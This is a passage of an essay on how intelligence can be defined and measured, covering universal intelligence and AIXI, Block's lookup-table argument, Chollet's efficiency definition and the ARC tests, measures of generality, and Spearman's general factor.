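Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, so one possible reply is to allow only natural machines. But it is hard to say which machines are natural. Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple machines, and they expect that switching between them would make little difference to very capable agents.

Müller searched for a natural machine before Leike and Hutter's proofs. He thought unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. In the coin-toss example, the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the strange one, while the strange machine needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one. Müller imagined a random walk among machines, in which each random bit turns the current machine into another that it can imitate. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure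 how natural that machine is.

He proved that the walk doesn't settle. He constructed an endless series of machines, each more likely than the last to imitate the next, so the walk can move along the series forever and never return. He compares this to a computer virus. Some smaller sets of machines do have a stable pattern, but someone has to choose the set.

He also gives a simpler reason to think other attempts will fail. We can relabel any machine's outputs, so that it prints one string wherever it used to print another, and we can't determine which labels are right by mathematics alone. This argument seems strong against a purely mathematical choice of machine, but facts about the world might still help us choose.

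Leike and Hutter also consider allowing only machines that need few extra bits to imitate an agreed reference machine, and that the reference machine can imitate with few extra bits. This wouldn't exclude all the bad machines. A machine can be rigged so that AIXI obeys a policy whenever it expects more than 0.001 from obeying, and this machine needs only 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. If the policy is simple, the ordinary machine also needs few extra bits to imitate the rigged one. We would also still have to agree on a reference machine.

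Legg and Veness mention a more practical possibility, a complex reference machine that could resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and physics, so that each challenge would be weighted roughly by how often it really occurs. This would remove most of the bizarre environments. But the weights would then depend on which tasks occur, and someone would have to decide where to count them, because a fish and an accountant meet different challenges in the same physical world.

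### Bennett's objection to software minds

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) thinks the problem starts with treating intelligence as a property of software. A program does nothing until hardware interprets it, so its success also depends on the interpreter and the world. He calls this common view "computational dualism", after Descartes's idea that an immaterial mind controls the body.

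Bennett instead describes an agent as part of its environment. In his account, a task is a set of inputs and correct outputs, and a policy is a constraint on which outputs to give. When several policies fit the examples seen so far, he recommends the *weakest*, the one that rules out the least. He proves that preferring weak policies is the most efficient way to learn from examples, and he treats that efficiency as an objective upper limit on intelligence.

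The proof requires all tasks to be equally likely and the "abstraction layer", a vocabulary for describing inputs and outputs, to be fixed. Bennett defends the first condition on the ground that unequal weights would mean the environment favors some goals over others, but equal weights are also a choice. The second condition matters because a vocabulary that makes many distinctions about weather and few about music yields more weather tasks than music tasks, so weighting every task equally gives weather more weight overall. Bennett has a good case against judging software in isolation, but his alternative still depends on how we describe the world.

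### A test made of random programs

Even after we choose a machine, nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run forever without our being able to prove that they do. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter compare their measure to randomness, which mathematicians can define even though no series of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

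I think this is the smaller of the two problems. An agent has no definite score until we have chosen a machine, but after that it has one, even if we can only estimate it.

Legg and Veness turned the measure into a usable test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoid calculating K by choosing programs at random. If we choose each bit by tossing a coin, we get a particular program of *n* bits with probability 2^(−n), so an ordinary average over the sampled programs already gives shorter ones more weight, as the measure requires. An environment that several programs produce gets their combined weight.

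For the reference machine, they used BF, a programming language with only eight commands, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond in a single round. Rewards ranged from −100 to 100, and they ran each program twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. They also replaced the bounded total with ordinary rewards over a fixed number of rounds.

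They tested six agents, mostly on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents came out in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. Random, which chooses every action by chance.
2. Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores what it observes.
3. Q(0), a standard learning method that estimates the value of each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
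5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own rate of learning.
6. MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learns a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. It stayed about the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the places of the observation and the reward. They admit that they tried only one reference machine, apart from small variations, but take some comfort that it was the first one they tried.

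The result is encouraging, but the comparisons were fairly easy. Most of these agents are improved versions of a simpler one, so the stronger agent probably does at least as well on most of the programs, and the choice of weights matters least in such comparisons. The exception was MC-AIXI, which learned slowly and, like the explorer in the earlier example, ranked lower when the test was shorter.

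Giving MC-AIXI more time to search for good actions consistently raised its score. Letting it learn patterns over a longer history made no noticeable difference beyond a length of about 8, though the estimates were too rough to be certain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly says that, with the right algorithms, more computing power and data should in principle keep raising the universal intelligence of practical approximations to AIXI.

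Legg and Veness also describe an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning program in small environments built from random patterns. Legg and Veness suspect that such patterns suit algorithms more than people. If so, the result reflects the test's emphasis on those patterns more than human intelligence in general. Their own test may have the same bias, since many of its programs with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

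### An agent that loses its legs

*Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* objects that Legg and Hutter's definition describes competence instead of intelligence. Someone who loses their legs can achieve fewer goals in many environments, but they haven't become less intelligent. The essay adds that a company can do far more than one person, but this doesn't prove it has a superior mind, because it also acts on the world through many more hands.

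One answer is that the body belongs to the environment. In the formula, the agent only sends instructions, and its legs are among the things that receive them. Losing its legs moves the agent to a different environment but leaves the rule π unchanged. Since universal intelligence averages over environments with and without working legs, the score stays the same, as it does if the agent gets stronger muscles or becomes rich.

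This answers the objection to the formula, but it makes the result depend on where the agent ends and the body begins. Legs seem to be outside the agent and memories inside it, but it's less obvious where to put the parts of the brain that process sight or control movement. Bennett would reject the division altogether, since he thinks an agent has no performance apart from the body and world through which it acts.

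Testing a real person also requires some way to connect the person to the environment. Legg and Hutter imagine someone pressing buttons on a keyboard. A person might immediately spot a pattern shown as a moving picture but miss the same pattern in a list of numbers. The formula treats these as different environments, but the choice of display still affects any test we can run.

Another problem is that the formula scores agents only on what they do, even when they could do better. A gifted child who finds the puzzles boring and presses buttons at random would get the same score as an agent that can do nothing else. If π includes the child's boredom, universal intelligence measures performance. To measure capability, we would have to specify how she would act if she cared about the reward.

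### In what sense the measure is task-independent

Universal intelligence is defined without naming any particular task, so it meets the weakest of the three standards. The sum includes chess and cookery without anyone having to add them. But the formula depends on a reference machine, and we can't calculate a score until someone chooses one.

Averaging over every computable environment does not rank agents the same under every weighting. Leike and Hutter's proof about dominance shows that no measure over all computable environments could, unless it left every pair of agents with different results unranked. We can get more agreement by considering fewer environments or fewer weightings, but then we have to say which ones we exclude.

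The measure also doesn't depend on how an agent works inside, an approach Legg and Hutter call "unabashedly functional". The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and many people doubt that such a machine would be intelligent. Legg and Hutter don't mind if a high-scoring agent works this way, because it would still succeed in a huge range of environments.

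They also don't count an agent as more intelligent for using fewer resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they write, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They do count learning quickly from experience, since an agent that finds the pattern in fewer rounds usually collects more reward. François Chollet goes further and defines intelligence as the efficiency of learning.

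## Measuring how an agent works or learns instead of what it can do

Universal intelligence and ordinary test averages are both based only on an agent's results. In 1981 Ned Block argued that intelligence must involve more than results, because a machine could in principle give every right answer without being intelligent. Some people respond by looking at how an agent works inside, while others, including Chollet, measure how it learns.

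### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block considers a definition based on this test, under which an agent is intelligent, at least in conversation, if it can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type.

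Block then imagines programmers who write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always makes sense. To keep that side's replies consistent, they write what his Aunt Bertha might say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth.

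The machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha on any question a judge could type, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves onto the other's board. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than something one person has more of than another. His example is still a problem for rankings, because any ranking based only on the hour of conversation would place the machine level with Aunt Bertha. Testing whether the machine can learn wouldn't distinguish them either. If the judge spends twenty minutes explaining a new card game and then plays it, the machine will play as Aunt Bertha would, because the programmers wrote down that conversation too.

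### Objections to the lookup table

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. If the programmers stored only one reply to each thing the judge might say, and the judge made fifty remarks, there would still be 10^750 conversations.

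In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber calculates the longest Turing test a memorizing machine could pass, given the physical limits on storing and sending information. The answer is at most a few seconds, according to a post about the paper, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This is fair, since an example that breaks the laws of physics can still refute a definition. But if a real machine converses sensibly for an hour, we can be confident that it isn't looking up whole conversations. Good results can therefore be strong evidence of intelligence even if they don't define it.

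A smaller table combined with some tricks is harder to rule out. Block points out that people misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to converse as well as most people might need much less memory. He describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program of about 200 lines, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

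Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition so that an agent counts as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without the work growing exponentially as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this condition is already about what happens inside the agent. It might also exclude humans, whose minds may only postpone the exponential growth until problems are longer than the ones they usually face. If postponing it is enough, a variant of Block's machine might qualify too.

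McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, denies that Block's table-lookup machine is obviously unintelligent. He assumes that a computer program might one day model a human mind. Software that speeds up other programs can replace a calculation with a stored list of its results. Repeatedly making such replacements in the model of a mind could in principle turn it into Block's table, without anyone having to invent the replies. McDermott concludes that if the original program was intelligent, we should say the same of the table.

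This is a good answer to Block's claim that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers. But these rules guarantee only that the answers stay the same, and Block disputes that the same answers mean the same intelligence. A printed multiplication table gives the same products as a pupil who works them out, yet few people would say the table can multiply. Block also says the processing in his lookup table is so simple that the table would be just as unintelligent even if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

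### Defining intelligence by its inner workings

Block gives us a reason to look inside an agent, but little guidance on what we should find there. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent, and he doubts that any single kind of processing produces all intelligent behaviour. He says intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what that is. We can use this requirement to rule out the lookup table, but not to decide whether a Martian is more intelligent than Aunt Bertha.

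Other people do name a process, such as planning, but we can't say which of two agents plans better without saying what they are planning. A satellite navigation program can find a better route than most drivers would, but unlike a cook, it can't plan a dinner party. Defining intelligence as abstraction, the ability to find what different examples have in common, leads to the same problem, because one agent may be good at finding patterns in melodies and another in chess positions.

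We could require an intelligent agent to plan, abstract, remember, learn and choose among methods. That definition wouldn't name any task, but it would be a list of mechanisms like McCarthy's, and we would have to decide how much each one counts. We would also need problems to measure them.

The AI researcher Pei Wang avoids such a list. Gignac and Szodorai's *Defining intelligence* (2024), which compares definitions from psychology and AI, quotes his view that intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. This excludes Block's machine, which starts with every answer it will need, and AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. Every person and every real machine has to work with insufficient knowledge and resources.

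But adaptation is a very broad idea. Gignac and Szodorai object that many factors can help something adapt, and bacteria adapt well while knowing almost nothing. Wang's definition also gives no way to compare two agents that have adapted to different things. If one immigrant learns the language of her new country but never masters its bureaucracy, and another does the reverse, we need to know how much each matters before we can say who has adapted better. Meumann made the same complaint about Stern's definition a century ago.

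A stricter requirement is that the system change its structure to suit the problem. Kriuk complains that a language model with 70 billion parameters doesn't become a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, when that would work better. But a model that can write and run programs can build a decision tree and use it, much as GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to predict the movements of guards in a maze. Whether the model has then changed its structure depends on whether we count the program as part of the model.

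Measuring how an agent works also requires finding out which process it is using. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses a modern version of Block's problem, which is whether a language model that answers a question is reasoning or only producing text that looks like reasoning. She thinks we lack good ways to measure machine cognition and suggests adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

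In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but only when he could see someone who knew the answer, because he was reacting to small movements that the person made without noticing. The investigators discovered this by changing the conditions of the test, without examining the horse's brain. Behaviour can therefore tell us a good deal about what happens inside a real animal or machine, as long as the tester varies the conditions enough. This doesn't work for Block's machine, which is designed to answer correctly whatever the judge types.

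### Chollet's definition

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that AI researchers have confused skill with intelligence. A developer can give a program great skill at a known task by building in knowledge of it, or by letting the program practise without limit. Neither shows that the program could handle anything else. Chollet thinks skill is what intelligence produces, and he defines intelligence itself as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He uses five main terms:

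- *Skill* is how well the system's finished program for a task does on average in new situations.
- *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning the task.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives while learning.
- *Generalisation difficulty* is how far a good solution differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training, allowing for what the system already knew.
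- *Scope* is the set of tasks we are considering.

In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over all tasks in the scope, of

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

where the value of a task is how much we care about doing it well. The full formula also averages over the different ways training might go, and it counts only those in which the system reaches the required skill. A system that usually fails to learn a task therefore earns less than one that always succeeds.

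Chollet measures priors with the same kind of program length that Legg and Hutter use. Let H(s) be the length of the shortest program for the solution *s* to a task, and H(s | A) the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it can also use everything in system A. Then

priors = (H(s) − H(s | A)) ÷ H(s).

If the solution takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but 800 bits given the system, the system's priors for this task are 0.2.

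Experience is the sum of how much each lesson could have reduced what the learner was still missing. Suppose one pupil learns everything she needs from the first ten lessons of a course, and another needs a hundred. All hundred lessons count as experience for the slow pupil, but only the first ten count for the quick one, because the rest contain nothing new for her. If the slow pupil fails to absorb some information, it counts again when the teacher repeats it.

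Chollet illustrates generalisation with points on a line. A program is given two examples: −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits both is that positive numbers are true, but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly, though it takes more space to write down. A task has high generalisation difficulty when the shortest rule that fits past examples needs many changes to work on future ones.

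### Two learners with equal skill

Suppose Dora and Emil start with the same knowledge and become equally good at the same card game, but Emil needs three times as much experience as Dora. The game has a value of 1.

| Learner | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dora | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Emil | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

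Dora's result is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.0, and Emil's is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. A test of skill would have given them equal scores. Emil's result is half of Dora's rather than a third because the formula adds their equal priors to their experience. If Dora reached this skill in only 40% of her attempts to learn the game, while Emil always did, her result would fall to 0.4, below his.

The formula also gives Block's machine an intelligence close to zero. The machine's table already contains a solution to any task that a judge could set in the hour, so its generalisation difficulty is close to zero. But we get this result only by examining what is in the machine before the test. From outside, it would seem to learn the judge's card game as quickly as Aunt Bertha. Chollet's definition therefore also depends partly on an agent's inner workings.

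Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the result in two ways, because it raises the priors and reduces the generalisation difficulty. A foal can walk within hours of birth, while a child takes about a year. The foal would still score very low for walking under the formula, because it was born with most of the solution. This makes sense if we want to measure learning, but it means that a better prepared agent may be rated less intelligent.

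*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it accounts for all of our "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence". Someone who works out a rare diagnosis from scattered clues seems intelligent whether or not she acquires a new skill. Gignac and Szodorai similarly regard learning as only one part of human intelligence. Chollet himself says that many definitions may be valid and that he wants one that is useful for AI research.

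### Where tasks come back in

The simplified formula names no particular task, but it includes a scope of tasks and a value for each one. Suppose Dora and Emil also learn woodwork, and Emil learns it more efficiently, scoring 1.2 to Dora's 0.4. If the card game and woodwork have equal value, Emil has the higher average, 0.85 to 0.70. If the game is worth three times as much as woodwork, Dora has the higher average, 1.70 to 1.35. By this formula, Dora is more intelligent whenever the game is worth more than 1.6 times as much as woodwork. Goldfeder and colleagues' "superhuman adaptable intelligence" has the same problem.

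Chollet writes that the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective", and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all agents on a single scale. He thinks human intelligence is specialized, much like physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and tests of these abilities would probably correlate, but even the fittest athlete couldn't survive on Venus.

He supports this with a puzzle called the travelling salesman problem. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a flat map. When they look for the longest route on the same map, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. Only the first task resembles the navigation that humans evolved to do.

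Chollet concludes that tests of general intelligence should use tasks that matter to humans, and that comparisons between systems are fair only if both can learn the same tasks to the same level. This is reasonable for someone who wants to build a human-like machine, but it doesn't help us compare a person with an octopus, which learns different things.

Human-like priors also introduce a reference to tasks, though less obviously. Chollet thinks an intelligence test should assume only the knowledge that humans are born with. He takes his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that includes four kinds: an expectation that objects hold together and persist, a recognition that some things act on goals, a sense of small numbers, and a grasp of basic geometry. Chollet acknowledges that an agent without this knowledge starts at a disadvantage.

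We also have to decide what counts as knowledge. Chollet doesn't count innate learning strategies as priors, because he thinks they are part of intelligence. But he says the line between knowledge and learning strategies is subjective, and that we could count the brain's machinery for navigation either as knowledge of space or as a way to learn. If we count it as knowledge, a person's priors go up and their intelligence goes down, although the person hasn't changed.

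The choice of programming language matters here, as it does for universal intelligence. If a solution is 1,000 bits long, a difference of a few hundred bits between languages could greatly change an agent's priors.

### The ARC tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, so he also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids made of squares in up to ten colours. One rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

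In one puzzle, the answer is whichever shape appears most often. In others, the solver completes a symmetrical pattern, or extends a diagonal line that bounces off a red obstacle. The puzzles contain no words, and the solver has to draw the whole answer, including choosing its size. An attempt fails if even one square is wrong, but the original rules allow three attempts.

The original set had 1,000 puzzles, and Chollet kept 200 private so that developers couldn't write solutions in advance. Each puzzle was meant to have its own rule. He reported that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and that most people could solve most of them without practice. This showed that the puzzles were solvable, but he hadn't yet tested a large sample.

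No machine-learning method at the time seemed able to solve ARC. Chollet thought that a program that matched humans on it could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this claim "highly speculative". He also listed several weaknesses, including that he hadn't measured how hard it was to generalise in each puzzle and didn't know whether success at ARC predicted success at anything else. He suggested that a better test would let people and machines experiment, and would score them by how much feedback they needed.

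Progress was slow until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the original test, or 87.5% with much more computing power. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but had harder rules, and the leading models at first scored below 10%. By 2026 models had almost solved the original test, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle.

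ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with interactive games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, which is close to the test Chollet had suggested in 2019. It reports that humans can solve all the games. The scores of AI systems rose within six months:

| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
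| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Astra's figure is from the Standard harness, and it reached 99.9% with the other one.

### What fast saturation tells us

These scores could have risen because the systems became more efficient learners or because they brought more relevant knowledge to the test. ARC limits what a system can learn from each puzzle, but not what it learned before. Developers haven't seen the private puzzles, but they know the format and can use a program to generate any number of similar puzzles for training.

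Under Chollet's formula, a model can score higher on a test but have lower intelligence. Suppose a model solves 10% of the puzzles, with generalisation difficulty 0.6, priors 0.1 and experience 0.1. Its intelligence is 0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.30. After training on millions of similar puzzles, it solves 90%, but its generalisation difficulty is now 0.2 and its priors are 0.7, while its experience is still 0.1. Its intelligence is then 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.225.

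These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To estimate them, we would need to know how much of the solution to an ARC game a model had already learned in training. Human players also bring prior experience, since most adults have spent decades solving problems and many have played a lot of video games.

The high scores show that a system can now enter an unfamiliar game without instructions and learn to play it in about as many actions as a person, at least with a suitable harness. It would be unreasonable to dismiss this as memorisation, because the system has to discover each game's rules while playing. But the scores neither refute the definition nor confirm that AI systems learn as efficiently as people over a lifetime. Although each game is new, they are all one kind of game, so success at them leaves the rest of the scope untested. ARC Prize says it is not claiming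 that Astra is AGI.

The short life of each version also suggests a problem with any fixed test of learning. Once a test becomes important, developers have a reason to prepare for it, and the more they prepare, the less it measures learning. Testers can keep making new kinds of puzzles, as ARC Prize has done, but they still have to choose the tasks each time.

### Generality instead of intelligence

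In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend that we stop trying to test AI systems for intelligence. They compare models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and find that models with higher ARC scores often don't rank higher on LMArena. ARC scores also didn't match performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text.

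This is a problem for Chollet's hope that success at ARC would carry over to other human tasks. It is weaker evidence against ARC as a measure of intelligence, because people may prefer an answer for being friendly or well laid out, and a model may extract names perfectly without having to learn anything.

Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind intelligence tests. *Generality* is the idea that a system should do well at many tasks, *stability* that some fixed set of tasks is enough to judge it, and *realism* that intelligence is a real property that explains its successes. They want to keep only generality, which they define as

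E(M) = the average of f_M(t) when we draw task *t* at random from Q,

where f_M(t) is model M's score on task *t*, and Q gives the probability of each task.

An example with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo illustrates the difference. The first engineer aims for good average performance across the three sports. The second prepares the robot only for handball and badminton, so it fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence" and also fails, because the sports' demands are incompatible.

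The second engineer's mistake is clear enough, but the paper assumes that the third engineer fails without showing that this must happen. Judging the path of a ball would help in all three sports. The first robot succeeds by learning something that "transfers flexibly across all tasks", which a realist could reasonably call athletic ability.

They also give a good reason not to rely on an average alone. One system may fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest, and an average can't tell them apart. They therefore propose looking at how success changes with difficulty, and offer a second measure of generality, 1/S, where

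S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh.

Here ψ(h) is the model's success rate on tasks of difficulty *h*, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves. The measure is meant to favor a model whose successes are close together in difficulty.

But this formula can rank a better model lower. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The first has an S² of 1/12 and a generality of about 3.5, while the second has an S² of 2/3 and a generality of only about 1.2. The formula may measure how tidy a model's pattern of success is, but we need another number to measure how much the model can do. Difficulty also depends on who or what is attempting the task, since recognising a face is easy for people and was hard for computers long after they could multiply huge numbers.

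The simple average is a more useful proposal, and it needs a task weighting, which Q provides. Dhar and colleagues say that a tester only has to specify a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time, but someone has to decide what the sample should represent. They also extend results from learning theory to show that testing on *n* tasks reduces the possible gap between measured and future performance by a factor of about √n, or ten for a hundred tasks. This result applies to future tasks drawn from the same Q and doesn't show whether we chose the right Q.

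Hanson calls nearly the same average "intelligence". The remaining disagreement is partly about the word and partly about whether anything inside a model explains why it does well at many tasks at once. An average can't show whether such an explanation exists, because two models can reach the same average in very different ways.

### Success at novel goals

Gignac and Szodorai define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. Their definition for machines replaces perception and thought with computational algorithms. They think AI researchers too often test systems on what they were trained to do, which measures achievement or expertise rather than intelligence.

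The word "maximal" in Gignac and Szodorai's definition improves on definitions that record only what an agent happens to do. They cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's intelligence scores and their typical engagement in intellectual activity. A bored child who presses buttons at random can still be intelligent by their definition, though a tester has to persuade her to try in order to measure her intelligence.

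Gignac and Szodorai make the definition measurable by requiring a new task with standard instructions and objectively correct answers. Ideally, test takers shouldn't know what type of question to expect. But their example of objective scoring is a vocabulary question about the word "ambiguous", which people can answer only if they have met the word before. The question could count as new even though it relies on old knowledge, but so could many questions that they would say test achievement.

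Their computational algorithms can be anything from simple rules to deep learning, so the reference to inner workings wouldn't exclude Block's lookup table. Requiring novelty would exclude it, because the table already contains every reply. As with Chollet's priors, we can't tell whether a question is new to a machine without knowing what is stored in it.

In 2024 they concluded that there was far more evidence of artificial achievement and expertise than of artificial intelligence. The results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken that conclusion, because games that come without instructions are about as novel as a practical test can be. How much the results weaken it depends on how similar the games are to the models' training data.

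Testing agents on new problems still requires deciding how much each kind of problem counts, because one agent may be better at new arithmetic problems and another at unfamiliar maps. That decision would matter much less if agents that did well at one kind of new problem nearly always did well at the others.

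## The general factor in test scores of people and models

People who do well at one kind of mental test usually do well at other kinds too. This is the best evidence that a ranking of agents can stay much the same when the tasks change. Psychologists explain this pattern in several ways, some of which don't involve any general ability.

### Spearman's school marks

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared how well pupils did in different school subjects and how well they could tell musical notes apart. *g factor (psychometrics)* lists his correlations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means high scores on one don't go with high or low scores on the other.

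| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, recount that Spearman explained it in 1927 by general intelligence, or *g*, a stable trait that affects every test score but can't be observed directly.

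If the scores on two tests follow bell curves, two people chosen at random rank in the same order on both with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between the scores. This probability is 81% for classics and French and 63% for pitch and music, compared with 50% by chance.

### How to extract a factor

Spearman assumed that each score has a general part and a part specific to the test. If we rescale all the scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

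score on test *i* = λᵢ*g* + sᵢ,

where λᵢ is the test's *loading*, meaning its correlation with *g*, and sᵢ is the specific part. The specific parts have no connection with *g* or with one another, so two tests correlate only through *g*:

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ.

Thomson (1951), in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability*, shows how to work backwards from the correlations to the loadings. For the first of three tests,

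λ₁ = √(r₁₂r₁₃ / r₂₃).

With French and mathematics as the other two tests, the loading of classics is √(0.83 × 0.70 ÷ 0.67) = 0.93. With English and music, it is 0.98. The two values differ because real correlations don't fit the model exactly, so Spearman combined all the possible fractions into a single estimate. The loadings listed for his six tests run from 0.96 for classics to 0.65 for music. They predict a correlation of 0.66 between French and mathematics, and the observed correlation is 0.67.

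With four tests we can also check whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. If it is, r₁₂r₃₄, r₁₃r₂₄ and r₁₄r₂₃ should all be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. For classics, French, English and mathematics, these products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close.

The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This share averages 63% in Spearman's data and usually 40 to 50% in studies of people.

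Many studies of AI models instead use *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between agents. This gives higher percentages because it doesn't separate out the variance specific to each test. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, a single factor accounts for a share *r* of the variance, but the first component accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. With five tests, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance when the correlations are 0.5, compared with 50% for the factor, and for 20% even when the tests are uncorrelated.

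### Do different tests give the same g?

Spearman held that almost any varied set of mental tests would measure the same *g*, a claim he called the "indifference of the indicator". If he was wrong, and each set of tests has its own *g*, then ranking people by *g* is only one of many possible ways to weight tasks.

Robert Thorndike tested part of this claim in 1987 with data from military recruits. He made six batteries of eight tests each, added 17 other tests to each battery one at a time, and compared the 17 tests' loadings on *g* across batteries. The correlations between batteries ranged from 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. So a test that measured *g* well in one battery usually measured it well in another.

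Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, compared the general factors (*g*) from three test batteries, with 42 tests in all, given to 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their family members. One battery emphasized verbal knowledge and finding rules, another emphasized visual patterns, and the third was the Wechsler scale, a standard IQ test. No task appeared in more than one battery, though all three included some kind of vocabulary test. The three *g* factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

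*Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five test batteries. The correlations between general factors are a little lower in children. In *Are the general factors from different child and adolescent intelligence tests* (2013), Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues compared six intelligence tests using five samples of 83 to 200 children and adolescents. Three correlations were above 0.95, and two others were 0.89 and 0.92.

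Some of this agreement follows mathematically from the positive manifold. If all tests correlate at *r*, the average of *k* tests correlates with the average of *k* different ones at *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.5, that is 0.5 for single tests, 0.83 for averages of five tests and 0.95 for averages of twenty. Changing the tasks therefore matters much less when both sets are broad. The correlations near 1 in Johnson and colleagues' study are higher still because they are between estimated factors, which exclude the test-specific components and errors that affect actual scores.

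Even if two factors correlate perfectly, we can't tell from that who will do best at a particular task. Johnson and colleagues estimate that *g* accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, and that much of the rest is also stable and measurable. A test of working out relationships in a family tree had a *g* loading of 0.85, while a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of only 0.31.

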